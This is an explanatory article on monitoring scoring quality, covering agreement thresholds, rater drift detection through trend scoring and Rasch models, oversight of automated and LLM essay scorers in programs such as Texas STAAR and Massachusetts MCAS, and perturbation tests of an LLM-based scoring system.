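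By the same reasoning, a fixed minimum can be unreasonable. If each response has only one human score and the raters correlate at 0.49, the ceiling is the square root of 0.49, or 0.70, so only a perfect judge could meet a minimum of 0.70. A result above the ceiling is also suspect, because the judge may have learned to copy the raters' mistakes. Wood and colleagues quote an earlier review that gave this warning about engines that agree completely with one human rater.

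### Which thresholds do programs use?

The most widely used limits come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which sets out guidelines for engines that work alongside human raters on high-stakes tests. Wood and colleagues list the main ones. QWK and correlation between human and engine scores should be at least 0.70. That QWK should also be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans, so an engine with 0.70 fails if two humans reach 0.90. The SMD should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

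*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the 0.70 limit as the point where the engine accounts for roughly half the variance in scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. This reasoning suits correlation better than QWK, which mixes ranking errors with differences in severity. The judge that adds one point to every essay passes both 0.70 limits but fails on the SMD, at 0.89, so a program catches it only by applying the guidelines together.

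The rule about human–human agreement is also unreliable because its result depends on the quality of the human raters. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the same engine exceeded human–human correlation by 0.05 to 0.30 when only rater quality varied. When different raters checked different engines, this comparison ranked some nearly perfect engines below mediocre ones.

ETS has separate guidance for PRMSE. McCaffrey and colleagues consider engine and human scores interchangeable for most purposes when PRMSE is above 0.95. The two sets of scores will then have very similar means and spreads, and there is little room for the engine's scores to reflect something other than the skill the test is meant to measure. A PRMSE below 0.70 provides very limited evidence that the engine measures that skill. This threshold is comparable to the reliability of at least 0.70 that programs often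 require of human raters. Human errors are more likely to be random than an engine's, which may be related to other characteristics of the test takers.

The choice of a threshold between 0.70 and 0.95 depends on the stakes, how much the engine's score counts, and what other evidence supports it. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest 0.75 for the hypothetical admissions test, which averages the engine's score with a human's. For the hypothetical school test, which uses only engine scores, they choose 0.80 for a related statistic that is unaffected by differences in mean and spread. Only one of the school test's five writing prompts meets that threshold, and the others need further analysis.

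Casabianca and colleagues tested how a low PRMSE affects students' results. They took an engine's nearly optimal scores for one item on an English proficiency test and deliberately made them worse. On the shortest version of the test, with 16 items, the original engine scores put 98.8% of students at the same performance level as human scores did. Shifting the mean of the engine's scores until PRMSE fell to 0.66 reduced this to 92.2%. Widening their spread until PRMSE fell to 0.68 reduced it only to 98.7%. The study covers only one item, but it shows that nearly equal PRMSE values can accompany quite different effects on students' results.

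It also shows that a modest shift has little effect on the usual figures. Moving the engine's mean by about 0.16 human standard deviations, just over the SMD limit, reduced PRMSE only from 0.986 to 0.955 and QWK from 0.896 to 0.884. A program that monitored either figure alone would probably dismiss the change as noise.

How a statistic is calculated can matter as much as the limit set for it. Casabianca and colleagues mention another item with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. If all three came from the same scores and the human errors were random, PRMSE would have to be above 0.4. One likely explanation is that the calculations treated rounding differently. Until version 7, RSMTool rounded engine scores before calculating QWK, but it now uses the unrounded scores. A software update can therefore change the QWK on a monitoring chart even if the judge and the essays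 stay the same.

### What to track beside an agreement figure

A program that monitors a judge should track the signed mean gap, the spread of scores and the full cross-table alongside any agreement statistic. The signed mean gap (the judge's mean minus the human mean) matters because QWK and PRMSE square the gap and lose its direction. Suppose the judge scores each of the 100 essays half a point too high in March and half a point too low in June. QWK is 0.91 and the correlation is 1 in both months, but the judge has become a full point more severe.

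The overall gap can also be close to zero when the judge is too generous to one type of response and too severe to another. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend comparing the means for each relevant group of test takers, and the limit is commonly 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations. For an LLM judge, the groups could be long and short responses. Even a correct calculation can mislead if the program chose a biased sample of papers to re-score.

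The spread of scores shows whether the judge uses the scale as the humans do. In the invented admissions test, the engine's scores had a standard deviation of 0.70, against 0.96 for the human scores, because it gave more scores in the middle of the scale and fewer 1s and 5s. Wood and colleagues list an accepted range of two-thirds to 1.5 for the ratio of human to engine standard deviation, so this engine would pass at 1.37. But if a judge's spread narrowed during training, the gaps between its rewards for good and bad responses would shrink, even if its mean and ranking stayed the same.

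The cross-table counts the essays that received each combination of human score and judge score. It can show differences that don't appear in any of the seven statistics. In this example, judges A and B score the same 100 essays.

| Human score | A gives 2 | A gives 3 | A gives 4 | A gives 5 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | B gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
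| 3 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Both judges match the mean and spread of the human scores, with 80% exact agreement and a QWK of 0.92. Judge A confuses 3s with 4s, while judge B confuses 2s with 3s. A data filter that keeps only essays scoring 4 or more would therefore misclassify 20 essays with judge A and none with judge B.

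## How is drift between scoring sessions detected?

Raters in one session can agree with each other even if the standard has changed since an earlier session. Testing organizations therefore use trend scoring, in which current raters re-score responses from the earlier session. They can also fit a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity in each period.

### Re-scoring old responses

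In McCaffrey and colleagues' case study of an invented admissions test, staff run a trend scoring study once a year. They draw 2,000 responses from the previous three years, half from domestic and half from international test takers, with at least 25 at every original score from 1 to 5. They mix these into the queue of current responses, and the raters can't tell which are old.

Staff then group the old responses by original score and calculate the average new score for each group. If the responses that originally earned a 2 now average above 2.25 or below 1.75, staff flag the task for drift. The same margin of 0.25 applies at every other score.

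Because the responses are the same as before, a weaker group of students can't explain a fall in their scores. But trend scoring works only for tasks that a program reuses. In the invented social studies test, people score each task only once, so there is no later session to compare. In such cases, McCaffrey and colleagues suggest checking raters' scores against other data, such as results on the multiple-choice section. This is weaker evidence, since students' writing can get worse while their multiple-choice results stay the same.

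Trend scoring also measures change, not accuracy. If last year's raters were too lenient, accurate raters this year will look severe.

### How the choice of old responses can imitate drift

A simpler analysis compares the average of the original scores with the average of the new ones. This is usually done with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change is larger than chance would explain. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the test's result can depend on which old responses the staff choose to rescore.

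In their example, the only possible scores are 1 and 2, and a re-scored response is equally likely to get either one, whatever its original score. The table shows the results for three different selections of 100 old responses.

| Old responses chosen | Original mean | New mean | Original minus new | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 6.83 |
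| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −4.66 |

A t value beyond about ±2 normally counts as evidence of a real change. The raters behave the same way in all three rows, but a program's conclusion would depend on the mix of scores it chose. With equal numbers, it would conclude that nothing had changed. With mostly 2s it would conclude that the raters had become more severe, and with mostly 1s that they had become more lenient.

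The cause is regression to the mean. Some responses earned a 2 by luck, and the luck doesn't repeat when someone else reads them. On this scale, rescoring can only lower a 2 or raise a 1, so a sample with too many 2s will tend to lose points. Real raters are far more consistent than a coin, so the effect is smaller for them but still present.

An unlucky selection can also hide real drift. Suppose the original session produced equal numbers of 1s and 2s, and second raters changed 20% of each. This year's raters are more severe, raising only 10% of the old 1s and lowering 30% of the old 2s. If staff choose 300 old 1s and 100 old 2s, the raters will raise 30 scores and lower 30, and the average won't change.

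Switching to an agreement statistic doesn't help. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, give an example in which 80% of responses earned the higher of two scores and kappa between raters was 0.50. With no change in the scoring, kappa falls to 0.41 if 90% of the re-scored responses had earned the higher score, and rises to 0.525 if 70% had. QWK changes the same way on longer scales. They warn that a program could pay for unnecessary retraining or re-scoring.

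One protection is to choose old responses in the same proportions as the original scores. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the paired t-test had an acceptable rate of false alarms with samples chosen this way. But a proportional sample contains very few responses at rare scores. If hardly any students reached the top score in the first year and many do in the second, the program has almost no old responses for checking how the best answers are scored. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing program, therefore chooses some responses in proportion and adds others with rare scores.

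Staff can also reweight the results afterwards, so that each original score counts as much as it did in the full session. Donoghue and colleagues found that reweighting gives the statistics the correct expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong. The same problem arises when a scoring engine re-scores a selection of responses that people scored first.

### Using the original second scores as a baseline

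The better remedy is to estimate how much the scores would have changed on a second reading in the original session. If that session included double scoring, the program already has the data. Staff take the double-scored responses whose first score was 1 and average their second scores. They also take the responses rescored in the new session that originally earned a 1 and average their new scores. The difference between the two averages estimates the drift at that score, and staff repeat the comparison for every other score.

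Statisticians call this conditional analysis, because each comparison is limited to responses with the same first score. The number of 1s and 2s in the sample then affects only the precision of each comparison. In the coin-flip example, second scores in the original session average 1.5 for both groups, and so do the new scores. The analysis correctly finds no drift in any of the three samples. It also finds the drift that the sample of 300 old 1s and 100 old 2s concealed:

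| First score | Mean second score, original session | Mean new score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.1 |

A program usually wants one overall answer as well. The combined test that performed best in Donoghue and Sgammato's study is

*z* = Σ *w*ₖ(*n*ₖ − *s*ₖ) / √(Σ *w*ₖ² SE²ₖ).

Here *n*ₖ is the mean new score for responses with first score *k*, and *s*ₖ is their mean second score in the original session. SEₖ is the standard error of the difference, or how much the difference would typically vary by chance. The weight *w*ₖ is the share of responses that originally earned score *k*. If the original session supplied second scores for 300 responses with a first score of 1 and 100 with a first score of 2, *z* in the example is about −3.0. Chance alone produces a value beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so the program would conclude that its raters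 had become more severe.

This formula can miss drift that goes in opposite directions at different scores, because the differences cancel. Another version prevents this by squaring the separate test results before adding them. Donoghue and Sgammato also tried versions based on Cliff's *d*, which compares every score in one set with every score in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first set's score is higher, minus the share in which the second set's score is higher. It doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. These versions performed almost as well as the t-tests.

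The simulations tested six combined measures under 78,750 sets of conditions, with 1,000 data sets for each. The number of score categories ranged from two to five, and the sample size from 50 to 1,000 responses. The simulations also varied the raters' severity, how sharply the scoring separated weak responses from strong ones, and how staff chose the old responses.

When the scoring had not changed, the paired t-test raised far too many false alarms if the sample had equal numbers of responses at each score, and generally too many if it mixed equal and proportional selection. The six conditional measures had average false alarm rates between 1.2% and 2.2% under every type of selection, below the usual 5%. Only the versions that add squares had clearly raised rates. This happened in 14 cases, 12 of which had samples of 50 responses.

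When the scoring had changed, the weighted test detected it 79% of the time on average. The smallest change in severity that the study simulated was half a standard deviation of response quality, so that figure is little evidence of how well the test detects smaller drifts. The test detected a change of a full standard deviation almost perfectly. It did poorly when severity stayed the same and the raters only became better or worse at telling strong responses from weak ones.

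### Does the 0.25 rule avoid the problem?

The rule in the ETS case study avoids only part of the problem. It treats essays with different original scores separately, so the mix of scores in the sample can't distort the result. But it compares each group's new mean with the original score itself, whereas conditional analysis compares it with the second scores from the original session. In the coin-flip example, the old 1s and the old 2s would both average 1.5 when rescored, so the rule would flag both groups even though nothing had changed.

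Good raters can trigger the same false alarm at the ends of the scale. Suppose that, of the essays one rater scored 5, a second rater in the same session gave 60% a 5, 35% a 4 and 5% a 3, for an average of 4.55. If this year's raters apply the same standard, the old 5s will again average about 4.55, and the rule will flag a fall of 0.45. If the raters have become more lenient and the average rises to 4.80, the rule will miss the change.

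The distortion is smaller near the middle of the scale, where a second rater can move a 3 either up or down. A program could correct the rule by centring the margin on the mean of the original second scores. In this example, old 5s should then average between 4.30 and 4.80. The program would still need enough responses to limit false alarms. With 25 responses and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the new scores, the mean would differ from its expected value by more than 0.25 about 4% of the time by chance.

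### Estimating each rater's severity in each period

Trend scoring in this form treats the raters as a group. Testing researchers often track individual raters with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. Its facets are the things that affect a score, usually the test taker's ability, the task's difficulty and the rater's severity. The model estimates them together, so a rater who happened to receive weak essays doesn't automatically look severe.

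To study drift, researchers give each rater a separate severity for each period, such as an hour, a day or a scoring session. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, sets out several models of this type. A common one is equivalent to

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = 1.7(*θ* − *β*ᵢ − *β*ᵣₜ − *d*ₖ).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives score *k* rather than the score just below it. On the right, *θ* is the test taker's ability, *β*ᵢ is the difficulty of task *i*, and *β*ᵣₜ is the severity of rater *r* in period *t*. The term *d*ₖ allows some steps on the scoring scale to be harder to reach than others, and 1.7 is a scaling constant. Because ability and severity are measured in the same units, raising severity by half a unit has the same effect as lowering ability by half a unit.

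If a test taker has an ability of 0.5 and the other terms are zero, the log odds are 0.85, so a rater choosing between these two scores picks the higher one 70% of the time. If the rater's severity rises to 0.5 in the next period, that share falls to 50%.

Simpler versions of the model, with one term for each rater and another for each period, show whether the group has become more severe but not which raters have changed. At the other extreme, *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) used a model that Uto describes as having a separate severity for every combination of rater, task and period. Adding terms to a model leaves fewer scores to estimate each one.

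Uto's model reduces this problem by assuming that a rater's severity is probably close to what it was in the previous period. It also gives each rater a single figure for how much their severity tends to change between periods. Uto reports that the model estimates severity more accurately than models that treat the periods as unrelated. The analyst must either decide beforehand how common strong drift is likely to be or compare several settings. The model also fits gradual drift better than a sudden jump.

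Another weakness of the basic model is that it assumes all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax this assumption by letting a rater's ability to distinguish strong work from weak change smoothly over a sequence of ratings, which can capture learning or fatigue. Their model also allows each score to depend on the quality of the work the rater saw just before. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes such a contrast effect in an experiment by Hughes and Keeling, where raters scored essays higher after reading a poor one, even when they had model essays to refer to. If weak essays cluster in one part of a queue, the contrast effect could look like leniency in a model that doesn't account for it.

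### What overlap does the model need?

If one rater's essays average 3 and another's average 4, the second rater may be more lenient or may have received better essays. Scores on separate sets of essays can't show which. Random assignment makes the sets similar on average, but the strongest evidence comes from essays that both raters score. Two raters can also be compared indirectly, through a third who scores some of the same essays as each of them.

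Large testing programs rarely have more than two people read the same response, so these connections between raters can be weak. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a linkage set, a collection of responses that most or all of the raters score. It should be large and cover the full score scale. The study also found that scoring each response with two people connects the raters better than using one person and a scoring engine. In simulations by DeCarlo that Park summarizes, the estimates were good even when raters had very unequal workloads, but the errors were larger for raters who scored fewer essays.

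The model needs links between scoring periods as well as between raters. If every response in June is new and all the raters have become more severe by the same amount, their scores will look just like accurate scores for weaker students. Re-scoring old responses provides the link between periods, so a program that uses the model still needs trend scoring or something similar. It could instead assume that certain experienced raters have kept the same standard, but whether raters have done so is part of what the program is trying to find out.

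### How much do human raters drift?

Most studies that look for drift find it, but few measure how much it affects students' results. Congdon and McQueen (2000), whose study Park reviews, followed 16 raters as they scored the work of 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each day's scores and found that severity differed significantly between raters, and between days for the same rater. But with so many students, even a small change can be statistically significant.

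Feedback during scoring doesn't reliably prevent drift. Hoskens and Wilson estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods of California's Golden State Examination and gave the results to the table leaders, who interpreted them for the raters. The most severe and most lenient raters drifted towards the group average, which helps only if the average is right. The study doesn't show that feedback caused this change, because a planned comparison with raters who got no feedback failed. Hoskens and Wilson believed that the table leaders had let the two conditions mix.

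In an earlier study that Park also reviews, Wilson and Case gave raters feedback based on half-day periods. Significant drift continued, and the feedback helped some raters more than others.

Over longer periods, a rater's past severity becomes a poor predictor of their current severity. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) examined the writing section of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable, which made them difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one administration to the next.

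Raters can also change in ways that a severity estimate doesn't show. A rater who starts avoiding 1s and 5s, for example, may give the same average score as before. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) tested indices for changes in accuracy and in the use of particular scores, using data from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam.

Park used statistical models to track the same raters month by month on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, and detected changes in their behaviour on both. In simulations, changes in raters' severity had a minimal effect on which score categories essays were placed in, while changes in how well raters distinguished the categories had a greater effect. Severity mattered little because Park's model estimates where each rater draws the line between scores and takes this into account when it classifies an essay. A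 program that reports raters' scores unadjusted is not protected from changes in severity in this way.

The best evidence of how much drift affects students' scores comes from a 2019 study of scoring stability by Measurement Incorporated. It covered a large test used in several US states from 2016 to 2018. The researchers compared raters' scores on validity papers with the reference scores, then applied the estimated changes in severity to students' results. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, scoring of short answers in English became slightly more severe, and changes in essay scoring were mixed. Together, the short-answer and essay changes moved students' scaled scores by less than one point.

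But a net effect can be small because changes on different tasks or traits offset one another. A student whose essay went to a rater who had drifted could still be scored with a larger error.

### Retraining, adjusting or dropping a task

If trend scoring reveals drift before live scoring ends, a program can retrain its raters and have them re-score the affected work. In the ETS case study, test development staff examine each flagged task and decide on the remedy. Separate results for each original score help staff choose. If only the responses originally scored 4 now receive lower scores, the raters probably need new examples on the border between 3 and 4.

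Statistical adjustment is an option when scoring has finished or retraining hasn't worked. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, by Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, describes adjustments for rater severity in a state's reading and writing results. Like WJEC's adjustments to examiners' marks, these adjustments can correct only a consistent shift.

Adjusting scores for rater severity also requires recent data. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested such adjustments on the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. According to Park's summary, severity estimates remained useful within the same period or for one to two months. After five or six months, adjusting scores with the old estimates did not help and could make the scores worse.

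When neither remedy is good enough, Donoghue and Sgammato describe two further steps. The program can treat the task as a different task in each year. Students still get credit for their answers, but the task no longer helps to place the two years on a common scale. In the most extreme cases, the program drops the task from the later year's results and loses the information it would have provided about the students.

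Donoghue and Sgammato give no numerical limit for either step. A significance test alone can't set one, because with enough responses it will detect drift too small to matter. A testing program can decide better by estimating how much the drift would change students' final scores, as Measurement Incorporated did, and weighing that against the consequences of losing the task.

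## How are automated essay scorers monitored?

Many testing programs divide scoring between people and a scoring engine, a program that predicts the score a human rater would give. McCaffrey and colleagues note that an engine gives identical responses identical scores as long as its scoring model stays the same. But those scores can become less accurate, so testing organizations keep checking them against human scores.

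### How an engine scores an essay

A traditional engine first measures features of the text, such as grammar, mechanics and the development of ideas. Language-processing specialists design these features to match the rubric. A statistical model then combines them to predict the human score. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) mentions multiple linear regression as a typical early choice.

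Suppose a regression on human-scored essays produces this formula, where an average essay has 0 on every feature:

score = 3.4 + 0.5 × development + 0.3 × grammar + 0.2 × mechanics.

An essay that scores 1 for development, −1 for grammar and 0.5 for mechanics gets 3.7, which rounds to 4. The scoring formula works only while the measured features correlate with the qualities that human raters reward.

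Newer engines use more complicated models. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the engine for the state's reading and writing tests. The engine scores each part of an essay with two models, one that predicts the first human rater's score and one that predicts the second's. For writing conventions, each rater gives 0, 1 or 2, and the student receives the sum.

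Suppose the first model gives those three scores probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of a total of 2 is (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.39. A total of 3 has a probability of 0.33 and the other totals are less likely, so the engine reports a 2. Because the two leading totals are close, Texas may send a response like this to a person.

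### How an unchanged engine can go wrong

The test takers may change. If students memorize a paragraph that raises the development feature by 1, the formula above adds half a point to their scores, whether or not a human rater would. Wood and colleagues advise refitting an engine after a major change in who takes the test, such as from fourth graders to sixth graders.

New tasks can cause similar problems. McCaffrey and colleagues warn against assuming that an engine that works on a few tasks will work on all of them. They also warn against relying on field test results, since students may not try as hard as they would on the real test.

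Other software can affect the scores too. If an update to the test website removed paragraph breaks, for example, an engine that measures paragraphing would score the same essays differently.

The human standard can also change. If a program retrains its raters to read the rubric more strictly, the old engine will keep applying the earlier standard.

Texas refits its scoring engine during live testing to keep up with current students and raters. The first essay models used in spring 2024 came from a 2022 field test. After people had scored a random sample of the early live responses, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, refitted the models and rescored every response. But if the raters have become more severe since 2022, the refitted engine will too, and its scores will still agree with theirs. Only a comparison with older scores, such as trend scoring, would reveal the change.

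### Routine checks and control charts

*Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) is an early model for this work. ETS was already using its e-rater engine alongside people on the TOEFL and GRE, two large admissions tests. Wang and von Davier investigated several ways to monitor both kinds of score and argued for one standardized approach across programs and over time. They wanted programs to be able to detect and correct changes in scoring severity.

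McCaffrey and colleagues suggest comparing the engine's scores with past distributions and looking for unusual numbers of responses at any score. A sudden rise in responses the engine can't score is another warning sign. These checks cost little because they need no new human scores, but a change in the students can produce the same signs, so people also need to score a continuing sample of live responses.

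The test publisher CTB tightened its overall limit on the gap between mean human and engine scores from 0.15 to 0.12 standard deviations, because a large overall gap makes it more likely that the gap for some group of students will exceed the 0.10 limit for groups. Wood and colleagues recommend giving the client a live dashboard that shows the distributions of human and engine scores and how well the two sets of scores agree.

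A control chart helps staff decide whether a change in the gap is more than chance. The classic type, the Shewhart chart, plots a figure such as the daily mean gap around its long-run average, with limits usually set three standard errors above and below. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018) applied control charts to speech scoring in *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*.

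Suppose people score 400 responses a day, and the gap between the human and machine scores on a single response has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard error of the daily mean gap is 0.6/√400 = 0.03, so limits set three standard errors from the average are 0.09 points away from it. If nothing changes, the daily mean crosses a limit about one day in 370. A shift of 0.2 points would almost certainly cross a limit on the first day, but a shift of 0.05 would cross one about one day in eleven.

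To catch small shifts, staff might use a second rule and investigate whenever eight days in a row fall on the same side of the average. With a shift of 0.05, any given eight days have about a two-in-three chance of triggering this rule, compared with 1 in 128 if nothing has changed.

### Finding the cause and testing updates

A widening gap between human and engine scores doesn't show whether the engine, the raters or the responses have changed. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend using the two sets of scores to check each other. Because the engine scores consistently, comparing raters' scores with its scores can reveal drift among the raters. Human scores can also reveal a new kind of response that the engine scores badly.

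To separate these causes, staff can first rerun the engine on saved responses. If the scores differ from the originals, something in the software has changed. The saved responses should pass through the whole system, because sending clean copies straight to the engine would miss a fault in how the test website stores text. If the engine's scores match, raters can re-score old responses to check whether the human standard has changed. If it hasn't, the new responses are the likely cause.

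The same saved responses are useful for testing an update. McCaffrey and colleagues call for automatic tests after any significant change to the code, and for a record of version numbers and changes in calculations. A new scoring model also needs a full evaluation of accuracy and fairness before it scores live responses. That evaluation should compare the old and new scores directly, since two engines can agree equally well with human raters overall yet give many students different scores.

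### Unusual responses

A standard scoring model may not detect an essay that is just one paragraph pasted five times, which a human rater would usually recognize, so programs add separate filters. The e-rater filters that Wood and colleagues cite send an essay to a person if it is very long, very short, repetitive, off-topic or full of errors.

Texas applies nine filters to responses, and six of them assign a score of zero without a human reading the response. These six detect blank responses, refusals such as "I don't know", responses mainly in Spanish, responses with too few words (fewer than nine for an essay), repeated text, and text copied from the test. The copying filter applies when 80% of an essay exactly matches the passage, question or directions.

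In spring 2024, these filters gave a zero to about 16% of third-grade essays, mostly for being too short or copied. Texas removes these responses before it draws the random sample for human scoring, so that sample can't show whether the filters are making mistakes. A program would need a separate sample of the automatic zeros to find out.

The other three filters send a response to expert raters if it contains vocabulary missing from the engine's training essays, uses language typical of off-topic answers, or gets an odd score, such as a high score for a very short essay. Experts agreed closely with the engine on the responses with unfamiliar vocabulary, so the contractor suggested that those might no longer need human scoring.

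### Ways to combine people and engines

In the most cautious arrangement, the engine only checks the human score. If the two scores differ widely, a second person rates the essay. The student's result comes entirely from human raters. A program can instead average the human and engine scores. ACT has moved towards this kind of shared scoring. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) reports that ACT's engine began supplying one of the two scores for each international writing essay in October 2022, and later did so in US programs. In the least cautious arrangement, the program reports only the engine's score.

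Suppose an engine gives a padded essay a 5 when it deserves a 3, and the human raters score it correctly. If the engine's score is used only to check the human score, the student gets a 3. If the two scores are averaged, the student gets a 4. In McCaffrey and colleagues' hypothetical admissions test, a second human rater scores the essay when the first two scores differ by more than one point, and all three scores are averaged, so the student gets about 3.7. If the engine scores the essay alone, the student gets a 5.

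McCaffrey and colleagues generally prefer averaging the human and engine scores when there is good evidence for the engine, because the combined score tends to be more reliable. They suggest using the engine as a check on the human scores when the evidence is less clear, and relying on people alone when it is weak. The first two arrangements produce a human score for every response, which can be used for monitoring. Monitoring an engine that works alone requires a planned human-scored sample and separate tests for unusual responses.

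### How Texas divides the work

In Texas, an automated engine scores most responses alone, and people score the doubtful ones. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to score at least 25% of responses in each subject and grade. These scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score is final.

To find doubtful cases, a separate statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score. Texas sends people the responses in the lowest 10% on this measure. In spring 2024, people scored 28% of the 9.7 million reading and writing responses, for these reasons:

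| Reason for human scoring | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual response | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

The low-confidence share exceeds 10% because the original and refitted models each flagged about a tenth of responses, and they often flagged different ones.

Only the random sample can show how well the engine performs overall. Texas chooses the low-confidence responses because the engine is likely to be wrong on them, so agreement should be lower there. Staff review separate daily reports on these groups. In spring 2024, all 24 questions met the state's agreement limits on the random sample. The agency told the Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, refits the engine and rescores every affected response if an engine fails to match human scorers well enough.

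School districts have questioned the results. Dallas sent more than 5,000 tests for human rescoring in 2025, and about a third came back with higher scores. That figure doesn't establish how often the engine is too severe, because districts have a reason to send tests whose scores look too low, and some of those scores would rise on a second reading even if a person had done the first. Rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right,'" as Judge Brister wrote in an opinion quoted in the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

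Texas has since added a safeguard for borderline students. From 2027–28, state law requires automatic rescoring when one more point would lift a student to the next performance level in reading and writing, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The agency started early and had people rescore such essays from the December 2025 tests. This helps students whose scores were too low, but it doesn't correct errors that put students just above the cutoff.

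### The 2025 scoring failure in Massachusetts

In 2025, a scoring engine gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state test, MCAS. A teacher in Lowell discovered the problem in July, when districts were checking preliminary results. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, describes three essays by the teacher's students. Two of the scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who reread it gave it a 6.

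The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. It also rechecked the score distributions of randomly chosen batches. The state education department said a temporary technical issue had caused the errors and was resolved in early August.

People were already scoring 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, about 140 of its 75,000 essays would have been affected. Even if each of those had lost six points, the average score would have fallen by only about 0.01, too little to push the average gap between human and machine scores past any reasonable limit.

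The Lowell official suggested that 10% might be too small a sample for such an important test. But the affected essays would make up the same tiny share of a sample twice as large, so the average would barely change. Reviewing individual disagreements would work better, because a 0 from the engine and a 6 from a person is suspicious on its own. Reporting results separately for each batch could also help. If all the errors had occurred in one batch of 5,000 essays, they would have affected 28% of it.

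### When the engine is a generative model

An LLM judge can score an essay from a rubric in its prompt, without any training on human scores. Casabianca and colleagues argue that using an LLM judge this way requires more evidence than using a traditional engine. An engine fitted to human scores should agree with them to some extent, but a prompted LLM has no such connection unless its developers fine-tune it on human scores. The testing program also often knows little about the LLM's training data, and can't trace a score back to a few designed features.

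Casabianca and colleagues want programs to document why they chose a particular LLM, how they wrote the prompt, whether it included scored examples, and any fine-tuning. Programs also need to compare the LLM's scores with human scores before use and throughout live scoring. They need to check consistency separately, because settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies, can affect the score. A simple test is to score the same essays several times with the same prompt.

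If no human scores are available, one suggestion is to combine scores from different AI systems to cover more of the skill being tested. This could offset the weaknesses of any one system. But if all the systems score padded essays too high, their average will also be too high, and only human scores would show the error.

Another check is to alter a response in a way that shouldn't affect its score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with a system from Acuity Insights, the testing company where both work. The test asks students how they would handle difficult situations and gives no credit for spelling or sophisticated writing. LLMs identify relevant features in each answer, and a regression model combines them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and rescored them.

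| Version of the answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Added description of the situation | 3.12 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
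| Rewritten at about a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Repeating the answer lowered the average score, but in an earlier study of another type of engine, it added 0.93 points on a 6-point scale. Describing the situation made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average score. The stock phrase raised scores slightly, as did more complex wording. The most complex versions scored a third of a point higher than the simplest, even though an LLM had rewritten the answers to keep their meaning.

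The system handled off-topic answers less reliably than the average suggests. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, only 35% received the minimum score. They recommend a separate filter for such answers. They tested only one system, which used recent GPT-5 models, and weaker models may be less robust.

These tests need no new human scores when the alteration doesn't change the quality of the answer, because both versions should receive the same score. A program can therefore repeat them after every update and check for changes in individual scores as well as the average.

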